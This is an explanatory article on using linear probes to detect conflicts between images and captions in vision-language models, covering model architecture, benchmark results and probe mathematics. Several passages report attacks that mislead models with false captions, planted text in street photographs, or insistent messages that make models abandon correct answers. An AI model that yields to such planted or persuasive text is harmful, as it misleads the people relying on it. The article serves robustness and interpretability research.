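# Linear probes for conflicts between image and text in vision-language models

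## How a vision-language model takes in an image and a text that disagree

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text together and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read scanned documents and browse the web. The image and the text can disagree because of a faulty sensor, a clerical error or a deliberate attack. For example, a model might receive a picture of a blue circle with the caption "an image of a red circle" and the question "What colour is the circle?" Since 2025, several research groups have looked for signs of this disagreement in the model's internal activations, often using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations to tell contradictory inputs from consistent ones. Where these signs could appear depends on how the model combines the image and the text.

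### From picture and caption to answer

Many open VLMs share one design. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, write it as a chain of a visual encoder V, a projector F and a language model LM, so that the probability of an output y is

p_LM( y | F(V(image)), embed(text) )

The encoder typically cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector of numbers for each. Some of the circle's vectors will carry information about blueness, some about a curved edge. The projector then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for its own tokens, the words and pieces of words into which it splits text. From here on a patch of blue circle and the word "circle" are the same kind of object, vectors of equal length in one sequence: first the image tokens, then the caption, then the question.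 (The number of image tokens varies a good deal. InstructBLIP compresses any picture into 32 of them, while LLaVA-style models use hundreds.)

The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. The seven smaller models that Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* have between 28 and 32. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. First the attention part adds a weighted mixture of information from the positions it can reach. Then the MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds its own output. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector h at a position:

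h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

A hidden activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers train probes on these vectors.

After the last layer, the model chooses the next word using only the vector at the last token of the prompt. It compares that vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, and each comparison gives a score called a logit. Whichever of "red" and "blue" has the higher logit is the more probable answer.

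The last token can get information about the circle only through attention, because no other route connects positions. Results from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that much visual information stays at the image tokens until late in the model. They ran models on pictures of objects in their usual colour and in an altered one, such as a yellow and a blue banana, and copied activations from the usual-colour run into the altered-colour run at a layer chosen for each model. Copying only the last token's activation switched the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 0–1% of cases. Copying the whole sequence's activations did so in 60–84%, and most of that effect came from the image tokens.

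These language models normally use a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, because developers train them to predict text from left to right. If the image comes first, the caption tokens can attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot attend to the caption. For example, if a picture of a blue circle is followed by a caption containing "red" in one run and "blue" in another, the activations at the image positions will be identical in every layer. The contradiction can affect activations only at the word "red" and the tokens after it. If the caption comes first, the image tokens can attend to the caption, but the caption tokens cannot attend to the image. In both orders the last token can attend to everything, so it is a natural place to look for signs of the conflict. Some VLMs relax the mask for part of the prompt, and the argument needs adjusting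 for those models.

### What counts as a conflict

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) defines an example as a question q, a text t, an image v, an answer a_T that the text supports and an answer a_V that the image supports. A cross-modal conflict exists when a_T ≠ a_V, as with the circle, where a_T is "red" and a_V is "blue".

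The question matters in this definition. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, start from a looser condition, that the information in the image and the information in the text differ. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every captioned picture, since a picture always contains more than its caption. They narrow it by distinguishing three types:

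- An object conflict arises when the text involves an object that the image lacks: the text supposes a cat, and the image contains only a dog. An object in the picture that the text leaves out does not count.
- In an attribute conflict both inputs contain the object but with different properties, as with a red apple in the text and a green one in the image. The circle belongs here.
- A relationship conflict concerns how shared objects stand to each other: a cat on the table in the text, on the floor in the image.

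Many of their examples put the contradiction in the question, such as asking "What color is the ball?" about a picture of a dog surfing with no ball. This fits the two-answer definition only if the question is recast as "Is there a ball?", to which the text implies yes and the image implies no. The right response to the original question is to reject it. A false caption is a cleaner case for an experiment because the question has two candidate answers without being recast.

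Even without a caption, an image can conflict with the model's parametric prior, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues open with the example of a model that is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, use the term context-memory conflict for any case in which information in the input differs from what the model stored during training. Either the image or the prior can determine the answer. In *Arbitration Failure*, the visible colour had the higher final score in 58% of 493 pictures for InternVL2-8B and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) covers the reverse task, where the question is about prior knowledge and the picture shows something altered. Five models that scored 86–96% without a conflict scored between 17.7% and 55.7%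 with one, because they reported what was in the picture.

Zhu and colleagues study a different problem under a similar name. They ask a model the same question twice, once with a picture of an entity, such as the Sydney Opera House, and once with its name in words. Neither input is false, but the answers may differ. In one dataset, LLaVA-7B gave different answers for 41.7% of the entities it could recognise. Some of these differences arise because the model is less accurate with pictures, so they subtract the 20.3-point accuracy gap between the two versions, which leaves a lower bound of 21.4% for true conflicts of stored knowledge.

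*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025), the source of the blue circle example, uses 5,600 such pairs, built from five shapes and eight colours, to keep stored knowledge, hard recognition and hard questions out of the experiment. Unlike a banana, a circle has no usual colour. The 2025 study covers only what it calls task-relevant direct conflict, in which the text explicitly gives an answer to the question and the image contradicts it. If the question were "What shape is this?", the red caption would still contradict the blue picture, but the contradiction would be irrelevant to the task because both support "circle".

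A model can also misperceive the image, which is different from a conflict between the inputs. Suppose the image shows a blue circle and the caption calls it red. If the encoder fails to separate blue from purple, the model may answer "purple", which neither input supports. If the model mistakes the blue circle for a red one, the experimenter will label the item a conflict even though the image and caption agree in the model's own processing. Experimenters therefore often ask the question without the misleading text first and keep only the items that the model answers correctly.

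### How often the text wins

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives three models prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. It tests each model only on images for which the model first answered a question like "How many waterlilies are there in the image?" correctly. A second test uses a false colour instead of a false number.

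| Model | Repeated the false count | Gave the true count | Repeated the false colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 45.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 37.7% | 79.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 30.5% | 85.2% |

With two to four objects, the models mostly did not repeat the false number, but beyond four they repeated it in up to 80–90% of cases. The average does not show this threshold. Some of the repetition may be obedience, since the models were instructed to give a description and were never asked directly about the number.

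Text can still mislead a model when the question is direct. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 920 multiple-choice questions that all of them had answered correctly. After one message arguing for a wrong option, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Accuracy was 84.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 69.9% for GPT-4o and 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are closer in size to the models in most probing work, scored 59.1% and 64.4%. The messages were much more insistent than a caption. Some were written as expert testimony, and all argued for the wrong option that the models had found most plausible.

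False text inside the picture can also mislead a model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, edited street signs and shopfronts in photographs and had 20 models guess where each photograph was taken. The median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. When the planted text named a place that could be located on a map, between 6.5% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) and 20.1% (Claude-Haiku-4.5) of the guesses were within 50 km of that place. The model receives these words through the vision encoder with the rest of the image, so the results are related to those for captions, but the numbers do not transfer directly.

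Whether a VLM favours text or image depends on the model, the prompt and the dataset. *Words or Vision* (2025) described a preference for text as "blind faith in text", but the evidence since then is much less uniform. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions (a dog with "A photo of a cat") and asked four models to report either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did far worse when asked for the caption, so the picture influenced them more. Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards the caption on two of the datasets and was fairly balanced on the rest. LLaVA-OneVision-7B repeats a false colour 99% of the time under one prompt but favours the image under another. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because it had the most balanced preference of the three models they tried on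 coloured shapes.

The order of the image and text can also affect which one a model follows. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage of text and a contradictory passage rendered as an image. On one of their two datasets, eight of the 13 changed which source they favoured when the order changed. InternVL3-8B strongly followed the text when the text came second and leaned clearly towards the image when the image came second. The LLaVA models followed the text in both orders, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in both. Causal masking is an obvious possible cause of the changes, because order decides which tokens can draw on which, but the changes in answers do not prove it.

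Barua and colleagues offer the most orderly account of this variety. They blurred the image and scrambled words in the text by degrees, and the preferences of four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) moved gradually towards whichever source was still legible. They then predicted the preference with both sources present from measurements with one source at a time:

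s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's, e_T and e_V are the evidence from each source alone, π is the model's preference between the two answers before any evidence, and the two β are weights fitted for each model and dataset. For example, if the text shifts the log-odds by +4 and the image by −3, with no prior preference, a text weight of 0.8 and an image weight of 1, the sum is +0.2. The model gives the text's answer, even though it weights the image more heavily, because the text was stronger evidence. The formula explained 80–86% of the variance in preference for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident source did clearly worse on all four, which counts against the idea that these models pick one input and ignore the other.

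### Why the answer is not enough

When a model gives the caption's answer, "red", the contradiction with the image may have left no internal trace, or the model may have detected it and still followed the caption. Nguyen and colleagues separate conflict detection from conflict resolution, and they point out that the two cannot be distinguished from the output or its probability.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model answers "red" because it prefers that concept, whichever input it comes from. Reversing the conflict can test this. If the image shows a red circle and the caption calls it blue, a model that follows captions will answer "blue", while one that favours "red" will still answer "red". This makes the model's behaviour easier to interpret, but it still only shows which answer the model gives.

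One way to detect a conflict is to ask the model whether its inputs disagree. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL-8B and GPT-4o mini judged correctly whether a conflict was present in 75–79% of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time. On Li and colleagues' altered street scenes, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the conflict in only 14.2% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 32.8%. A prompt designed to make the models aware of conflicts raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%. Because these reports depend so much on the prompt's wording, they are a poor measure of what the model has detected. They are also outputs, which pass through the same last token as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a linear probe on the hidden activations, which bypasses the output.

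## Training a linear probe on hidden activations

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features at each layer to predict the class of the image, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A probe can test for any property that an experimenter can label, even one that the network didn't learn to predict, such as whether a caption contradicts a picture.

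### The procedure

For coloured shapes with captions, an experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Build labelled pairs. An inconsistent pair, such as a blue circle with the caption "red", gets the label y = 1, and a consistent pair gets y = 0. Each colour should appear equally often under both labels, or the probe can succeed by colour alone.
2. Split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. The 5,600 inconsistent pairs that Nguyen and colleagues built contain only 280 combinations of shape, picture colour and caption colour, about 20 pictures of each. A random split would put near-copies of training items in the test set, so they used different colours for training and testing.
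3. Run the frozen model on every pair. "Frozen" means that its weights stay fixed throughout.
4. Store the activations for a chosen layer, token and site. The site is the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream.
5. Fit a linear classifier to the training activations.
6. Choose the settings, such as when to stop training, on the validation set. Hua and colleagues held back 20% of their training data for this. They trained each probe for 1,000 passes and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss.
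7. Test the chosen probe once on the test set. An experimenter who tries several versions there and keeps the best has turned it into a second validation set.
8. Repeat the fitting and testing for each layer.

Running the model takes most of the time. Hua and colleagues needed up to ten hours to compute the activations for one model, dataset and type of question, and at most an hour for the probes and a clustering analysis together. If the activations are stored, the model has to run only once. Storing activations for 5,600 pairs, at one token and one site per layer, takes about 1.1 gigabytes for a 28-layer model with 3,584 coordinates per activation and two bytes per number. Alain and Bengio could train on about 6,000 examples per second with stored activations, compared with 100 when they ran ResNet-50 each time.

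### The classifier and its loss

For an activation h, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight vector w has one number for each coordinate of h, and the bias b is a single number. The sum w·h + b is called a logit, like the word scores at the model's output. The sigmoid converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability p that the pair is inconsistent. Since p exceeds 0.5 exactly when the logit is positive, the boundary between the two predictions is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in many dimensions.

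Take an activation with only three coordinates, h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8), and a probe with w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and b = −1.0. Then

w·h + b = 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.6

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83

The probe classifies this pair as inconsistent. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

L = −[ y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p) ]

If the probe assigns a probability of 0.83 to a pair being inconsistent, the loss is −ln 0.83, or about 0.19, when the pair is inconsistent and −ln 0.17, or about 1.77, when it is consistent. The loss is therefore much larger when the probe is confident and wrong than when it is confident and right.

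The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and here it has a simple form: (p − y)·h for the weights and p − y for the bias. Suppose the pair was consistent, so that p − y = 0.83. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step gives

w ← (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) − 0.083 × (1.2, −0.4, 0.8) ≈ (1.40, −0.97, 0.43)

b ← −1.0 − 0.083 ≈ −1.08

For the same activation, the logit is now 1.33 and p is 0.79. The probe is still wrong, but the loss has fallen from 1.78 to 1.56. If the pair had been inconsistent, the step would have been in the opposite direction and about a fifth as long.

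In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier with this loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. A poor result is therefore unlikely to be due to the probe's starting weights.

For more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class and converts the scores Wh + b into probabilities with the softmax function. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this form on three reasoning VLMs in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. Their four classes are no conflict, image against text, image against parametric prior, and text against parametric prior.

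### What the penalties do to the weights

If some hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, the loss above has no minimum. Multiplying w and b by a larger number always makes the correct predictions more confident and the loss smaller, so the weights would grow for as long as training continued. Experimenters usually add a penalty on large weights:

L2: average loss + λ·Σ w_j²

L1: average loss + λ·Σ |w_j|

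The constant λ, chosen on the validation set, sets the strength of the penalty. L2 pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so in the example above it pulls three times as hard on the weight of 1.5 as on the weight of 0.5. All the weights shrink, but few become exactly zero. L1 pulls equally hard on both, so small weights reach zero and stay there unless using that coordinate reduces the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty.

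The L1 and L2 penalties also differ when several coordinates carry the same information. Suppose two coordinates are exact copies and their weights must sum to 2. The L2 penalty is 4 if all the weight is on one coordinate and 2 if it is split evenly, so L2 spreads the weight. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor spreading the weight.

Nguyen and colleagues used an L1 penalty (lasso logistic regression), which can make a probe easier to inspect by setting most of its weights to zero. But a coordinate with zero weight may still be related to the conflict, since another coordinate may have made it redundant. Tang and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step and acts much like L2. Both penalties depend on the scale of the coordinates, so researchers commonly rescale the coordinates to equal variance first, computing the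 scale from the training data alone.

### Scoring the probe

Suppose a probe gives four inconsistent test pairs the scores 0.95, 0.83, 0.70 and 0.45, and five consistent ones the scores 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe correctly classifies three of the four inconsistent pairs and four of the five consistent ones, so its accuracy is 7/9, or about 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, 75% and 80%, which is 77.5%.

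AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent pair scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such comparisons here, and the inconsistent pair scores higher in 18 of them. In the other two, inconsistent pairs scoring 0.70 and 0.45 are compared with a consistent pair scoring 0.75. The AUC is therefore 18/20 = 0.90.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate better reflects how someone might use a probe as an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of consistent pairs that the probe flags, and recall is the share of inconsistent pairs that it flags. If flagging one in five consistent pairs is acceptable, a threshold just above 0.40 lets the probe catch all four inconsistent pairs. If no false alarms are acceptable, the threshold must be above 0.75, and recall drops to 50%.

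Plain accuracy becomes misleading when conflict is rare. In Tang and colleagues' data, only about 4–7% of the tokens that each model generated carry a conflict label. A classifier that never reported a conflict would be right about 93–96% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. They therefore report AUC and recall at a 10% false-positive rate, and the two can give quite different impressions. On individual tokens from R1-Onevision-7B, their linear probe for conflicts between the image and the model's prior had an AUC of 86.3% but a recall of 56.8%. (What share of the alarms would be correct depends also on how common conflicts are.)

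Because conflicts are rare, a probe can learn to predict "no conflict" every time. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues gave conflict tokens roughly 8 to 12 times the weight of ordinary ones in the loss. In a two-class probe, a tenfold weight raises the logit by about ln 10, or 2.3, so an output of 0.83 from a probe trained this way does not mean that 83% of such tokens involve a conflict.

### Why accuracy on the training data is no evidence

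A linear classifier sounds too simple to memorise anything, but with thousands of coordinates it can memorise a great deal. There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many of these a hyperplane can separate:

C(N, n) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ]

Here n is the number of adjustable parameters, which is d + 1 for a probe with d weights and a bias. The formula assumes that the points are in general position. For hyperplanes through the origin, Orhan (2014) defines this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* to mean that any n or fewer of the points are linearly independent. With a bias, the same condition applies after a 1 is appended to each activation. In a plane, this means no three points lie on a line.

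The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out. Take a labelling of the first N points that some hyperplane separates. If such a hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it very slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. If it cannot, the new point's side is already settled, and the old labelling produces one. Having to pass through a given point uses up one adjustable parameter, so the number of labellings that produce two is C(N, n−1), and

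C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n−1)

In a plane, where n = 3, a line can separate three points under all 8 labellings, four points under 14 of 16, and six points under 32 of 64, or half.

The important case for probes is N ≤ d + 1, where every labelling is separable if the points are in general position. Requiring w·h + b to equal 1 for each example labelled 1 and −1 for each example labelled 0 gives N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which then have a solution. Two of the three models that Tang and colleagues studied have activations with d = 3,584 coordinates, so a linear probe on them can fit 3,585 such examples perfectly even if the labels are random.

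Almost all labellings remain separable well past 3,585 examples. The formula puts the share above 99.99% at 6,800 examples and at a half at 7,170, which is twice the number of parameters. Many probing experiments are well inside this range. Hua and colleagues had 2,470 training images from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and 80% of that is 1,976. Whether each image supplies one pair or two, a probe on activations of this size could fit almost any labels for the pairs.

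Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable in that case, though the exact number is harder to find. For instance, no classifier can separate two identical activations with different labels. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit for real data, but it is so high that a lightly penalised probe should still reach 100% accuracy on the training set, whether or not the activations encode conflict.

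Alain and Bengio had the same worry about layers with hundreds of thousands of features, so for Inception v3, another image classifier, they gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen features. Most work on VLMs keeps all the features and tests the probe on unseen data instead. Hua and colleagues tested on 2,486 images not used in training, where memorised labels don't help. Good accuracy on such images rules out pure memorisation, but the probe may still have found a difference between the two groups other than conflict, so researchers add control tasks and other checks.

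### Choosing the token, the layer and the site

Since the causal mask keeps a caption from affecting image tokens that come before it, a probe on those tokens should do no better than chance. If it does better, the images must differ between the consistent and inconsistent pairs.

Hua and colleagues put the caption before the question in their prompts, so a conflict signal at the caption's colour or object word would show that the model compares the picture and caption before it processes the question. A signal at the last token, which comes after the question, may depend on the task, and Hua and colleagues trained separate probes for questions about the image and questions about the caption. Tang and colleagues instead probed the tokens that the model generates as it reasons. Their labels concern the claim the model is making at that point, not whether the original inputs disagree.

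Comparing probe accuracy across layers needs similar care. If every prompt ends with the same token, as with "Answer:" in Hua and colleagues' experiments, the activation at that token is identical for every example before the first layer. A probe there must perform at chance, whatever the model's abilities. Accuracy can rise in later layers for two reasons. The network may rearrange existing information into a form the probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio stress that a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so the improvement they saw in ResNet-50 came from such rearrangement. At a single token in a VLM, attention can also bring in information from other positions. If accuracy at the last token jumps at layer 10, the model may have compared the picture and caption in that layer, or it may have compared them earlier, at the caption's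 tokens, and copied the result to the last token. Probing the caption's tokens as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

In the last few layers, the final token's activation mostly encodes the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained there may detect that two answers, such as "red" and "blue", are both likely. That also distinguishes inconsistent image-text pairs from consistent ones, but it is less interesting than finding that the model represents the mismatch in earlier layers.

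Information that one layer writes into the residual stream remains there unless later layers cancel it, while a layer's attention and MLP outputs hold only that layer's contribution. Nguyen and colleagues found that probe accuracy on the attention output declined in the final few layers. This suggests that attention in those layers no longer writes a conflict signal in a form that a linear probe can read, but the signal could still be present in the residual stream.

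Choosing the best of many layers by test accuracy also biases the reported accuracy upward. Suppose a model has 28 layers, none of which carries a conflict signal, and the experimenter tests one probe per layer on 200 balanced examples. Each accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 28 would average about 57%, which might look like a weak signal. With 5,000 test examples, it would average about 51.4%. The actual bias is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but testing three sites per layer instead of one increases it by raising the number of probes to 84.

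The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and report its test result, or to show results for every layer, as Hua and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues do. Tang and colleagues scanned all the layers and chose layer 20 for the two 28-layer models and layer 39 for the 40-layer one. They describe an 80/20 split into training and test data but no third set for choosing the layer, so their headline figures may be slightly too high. Choosing the layer this way is unlikely to account for much of the result, because there were about 500 test samples per model, each containing many tokens, and the AUCs were above 90%.

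### Linear probes, MLP probes and differences of means

An MLP probe replaces the hyperplane with a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary. Tang and colleagues trained one with three hidden layers and about 4.3 million parameters for a 7B model, some 300 times as many as their linear probe. An MLP probe can find signals that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute things that the model doesn't. If an activation contained the picture's colour and the caption's colour separately, the probe could learn to compare them even if the model never did. Alain and Bengio also objected on practical grounds, because probes with several layers lose the convexity that makes linear probes easy to train.

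Tang and colleagues conclude that the MLP adds less than two points of AUC and that conflicts are therefore mostly linearly separable. Their own results are less tidy. These are the AUCs, in per cent, on individual tokens, for recognising tokens without any conflict and tokens where the text contradicts the model's prior:

| Model | No conflict, linear | No conflict, MLP | Text against prior, linear | Text against prior, MLP |
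|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 81.7 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 83.0 | 95.5 | 94.2 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 88.7 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 88.7 |

The MLP scored 7 to 14 points higher than the linear probe at detecting whether a token involves any conflict, but 7 to 9 points lower on conflicts between text and prior. The losses probably reflect how well the MLP trained, because a network of that size can approximate any boundary that a linear probe can draw. The gains suggest that a linear probe misses part of the signal at single tokens. Tang and colleagues' main figures use the highest score within each annotated phrase, which narrows the gaps in these columns to between 3 and 5.5 points. A linear probe still does well by that measure, but the claim of "less than two points" understates the gaps.

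A difference of means is simpler than either kind of probe because there is no loss to minimise. The experimenter averages the activations of the inconsistent pairs, subtracts the average for the consistent pairs, and uses the result as w. If the activations in both groups scatter equally in every direction, w is also the best direction for telling the two groups apart.

The difference of means does worse than logistic regression when something irrelevant varies a lot. For example, suppose two coordinates of h are (s + y, s), where y is 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise, and s is a large number that depends on something like caption length. If the average of s is similar in both groups, the difference of means is (1, 0), and the resulting score, s + y, mostly measures caption length. Logistic regression can find w = (1, −1), which cancels s and leaves y. It can therefore put a large weight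 on a coordinate that conflict does not change, such as the second one here. The difference of means is easier to interpret because it is the average shift that goes with a conflict, and researchers often prefer it when they want to add a direction to the activations and see what the model does. It also needs to be tested on unseen data. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, each group's average is noticeably closer to the activations used to compute it than to new ones, so even randomly labeled groups can look separable on the data used to compute the direction.

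## What it means that a conflict is linearly decodable

A conflict is linearly decodable at a given layer, token and site if some weights w and bias b make the score w·h + b separate inconsistent pairs from consistent ones, including pairs that the probe did not see in training. The separation need not be perfect, so the claim always includes an accuracy. It also includes a set of inputs, because a probe that works on coloured shapes may fail on photographs. An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe could do if the model never compared the picture with the caption.

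*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the common claim that language models store features linearly. The first is that the model represents a feature linearly, so that the feature adds its own direction to the activation. Linear decodability refers to the second meaning, which is that the feature is linearly accessible, so that a linear probe can extract it.

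Nguyen and colleagues go further, calling the conflict "explicitly encoded" and hoping to use their probe to tell whether an intervention raises or lowers the model's awareness of it. Linear decodability is easy to confuse with four other claims: that the activations contain information about the conflict in some form, that the model computed this information for a purpose, that the model uses it to choose an answer, and that the model is aware of the conflict. High accuracy on unseen pairs establishes only the first of these.

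### Information and how easily a probe can extract it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before the activation R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the pairs are inconsistent, H(T) is one bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data, in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R), so an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activation contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the conflict.

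A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers who prefer linear probes worry that a complex probe may pick up signals that the model does not use.

Another problem with mutual information is that processing cannot add information. If different sentences always produce different activations, then the activations of BERT, a language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Likewise, a picture of a blue circle and the word "red" are enough to determine whether the two agree, so all the information is present before the language model's first layer unless the vision encoder loses the circle's colour. Pimentel and colleagues accept this result and conclude that the field needs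 a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

Xu and colleagues offer one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a family V of predictors and count only the information that some member of the family can exploit:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without the activation, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest with it. The difference is mutual information if V contains every function, and the information a linear probe can read if V contains only logistic regressions. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from layer to layer, which fits the probes' error falling across the layers of ResNet-50.

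### Computation, use and awareness

A property can be linearly decodable from tokens before the language model has processed them. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, took one image token and one caption token from each of 200 examples as they entered the language model. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds perfectly for every model and dataset they tested. They then removed or swapped the markers that introduce the image and the caption. For the three VLMs they examined, accuracy at reporting the caption fell to around chance, although the caption's own tokens entered the model unchanged. A likely reason is that the caption sits among other text, so distinguishing image tokens from text tokens isn't enough to identify the caption.

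Training can also produce features with no obvious use at the position where a probe finds them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) considers three possible causes: predicting the next token, preparing for later tokens, and sharing weights across positions.

An arithmetic experiment shows that information can be linearly decodable from a model that does not use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For example, 255 in base 16 has 15 in its lowest position. The models answered 99.83% of held-out problems correctly. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Linear probes recovered the quotient N/B^D from the token that holds D with R² = 0.96, which on its own would suggest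 that the models used this method.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read for another problem. If the other problem had a different N or B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient depends on both. If it had a different D, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were reading D from this token, not the quotient. The quotient might still affect the answer by another route, but a search for a small circuit that could do the task found mostly separate routes for N, B and D. Some of the intermediate quantities were also almost as decodable in untrained networks as in trained ones.

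Yonatan Belinkov points out in his 2022 review of probing classifiers that a probe can show a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the model's predictions depend on the property. Claiming that "the model is aware of the conflict" requires still more evidence, because it suggests, at a minimum, that the model could report the conflict or act on it, and a probe's accuracy measures neither. A probe's label can also mislead, because the experimenter chose it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces one probe's signal mainly to two features in the earliest layer, both of which respond to derogatory language. Such a probe can score well by recognising insults, even if its label suggests a different judgement.

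### Why a conflict is harder to decode than a colour

Whether an image and its caption conflict depends on both the colour in the image and the colour in the caption, unlike whether the image is blue, which depends only on the image. If a dataset balances the colours across the conflict and no-conflict labels, neither colour predicts a conflict on its own, but the two together determine whether there is one.

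Suppose the activation at the last token is an additive code:

h = u(image colour) + v(caption colour)

This is a reasonable starting point, because attention can copy the two colours to the last token separately and the residual stream adds them together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives some support for codes of this kind in language models. It shows that codes that combine each word with its role, such as subject or object, can account for trained linear probes and can be used to construct them.

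On an additive code, every linear score splits into a part for the image and a part for the caption:

w·h + b = f(image colour) + g(caption colour)

Now take two colours, a and b, and add up the scores for the two matching pairs and for the two mismatched pairs:

matching: [f(a) + g(a)] + [f(b) + g(b)]

mismatched: [f(a) + g(b)] + [f(b) + g(a)]

The two mismatched pairs have the same total score as the two matching pairs. To get all four right, a probe would have to score both mismatched pairs above its threshold and both matching pairs at or below it, which would make the mismatched total larger. So the probe must get at least one of the four wrong.

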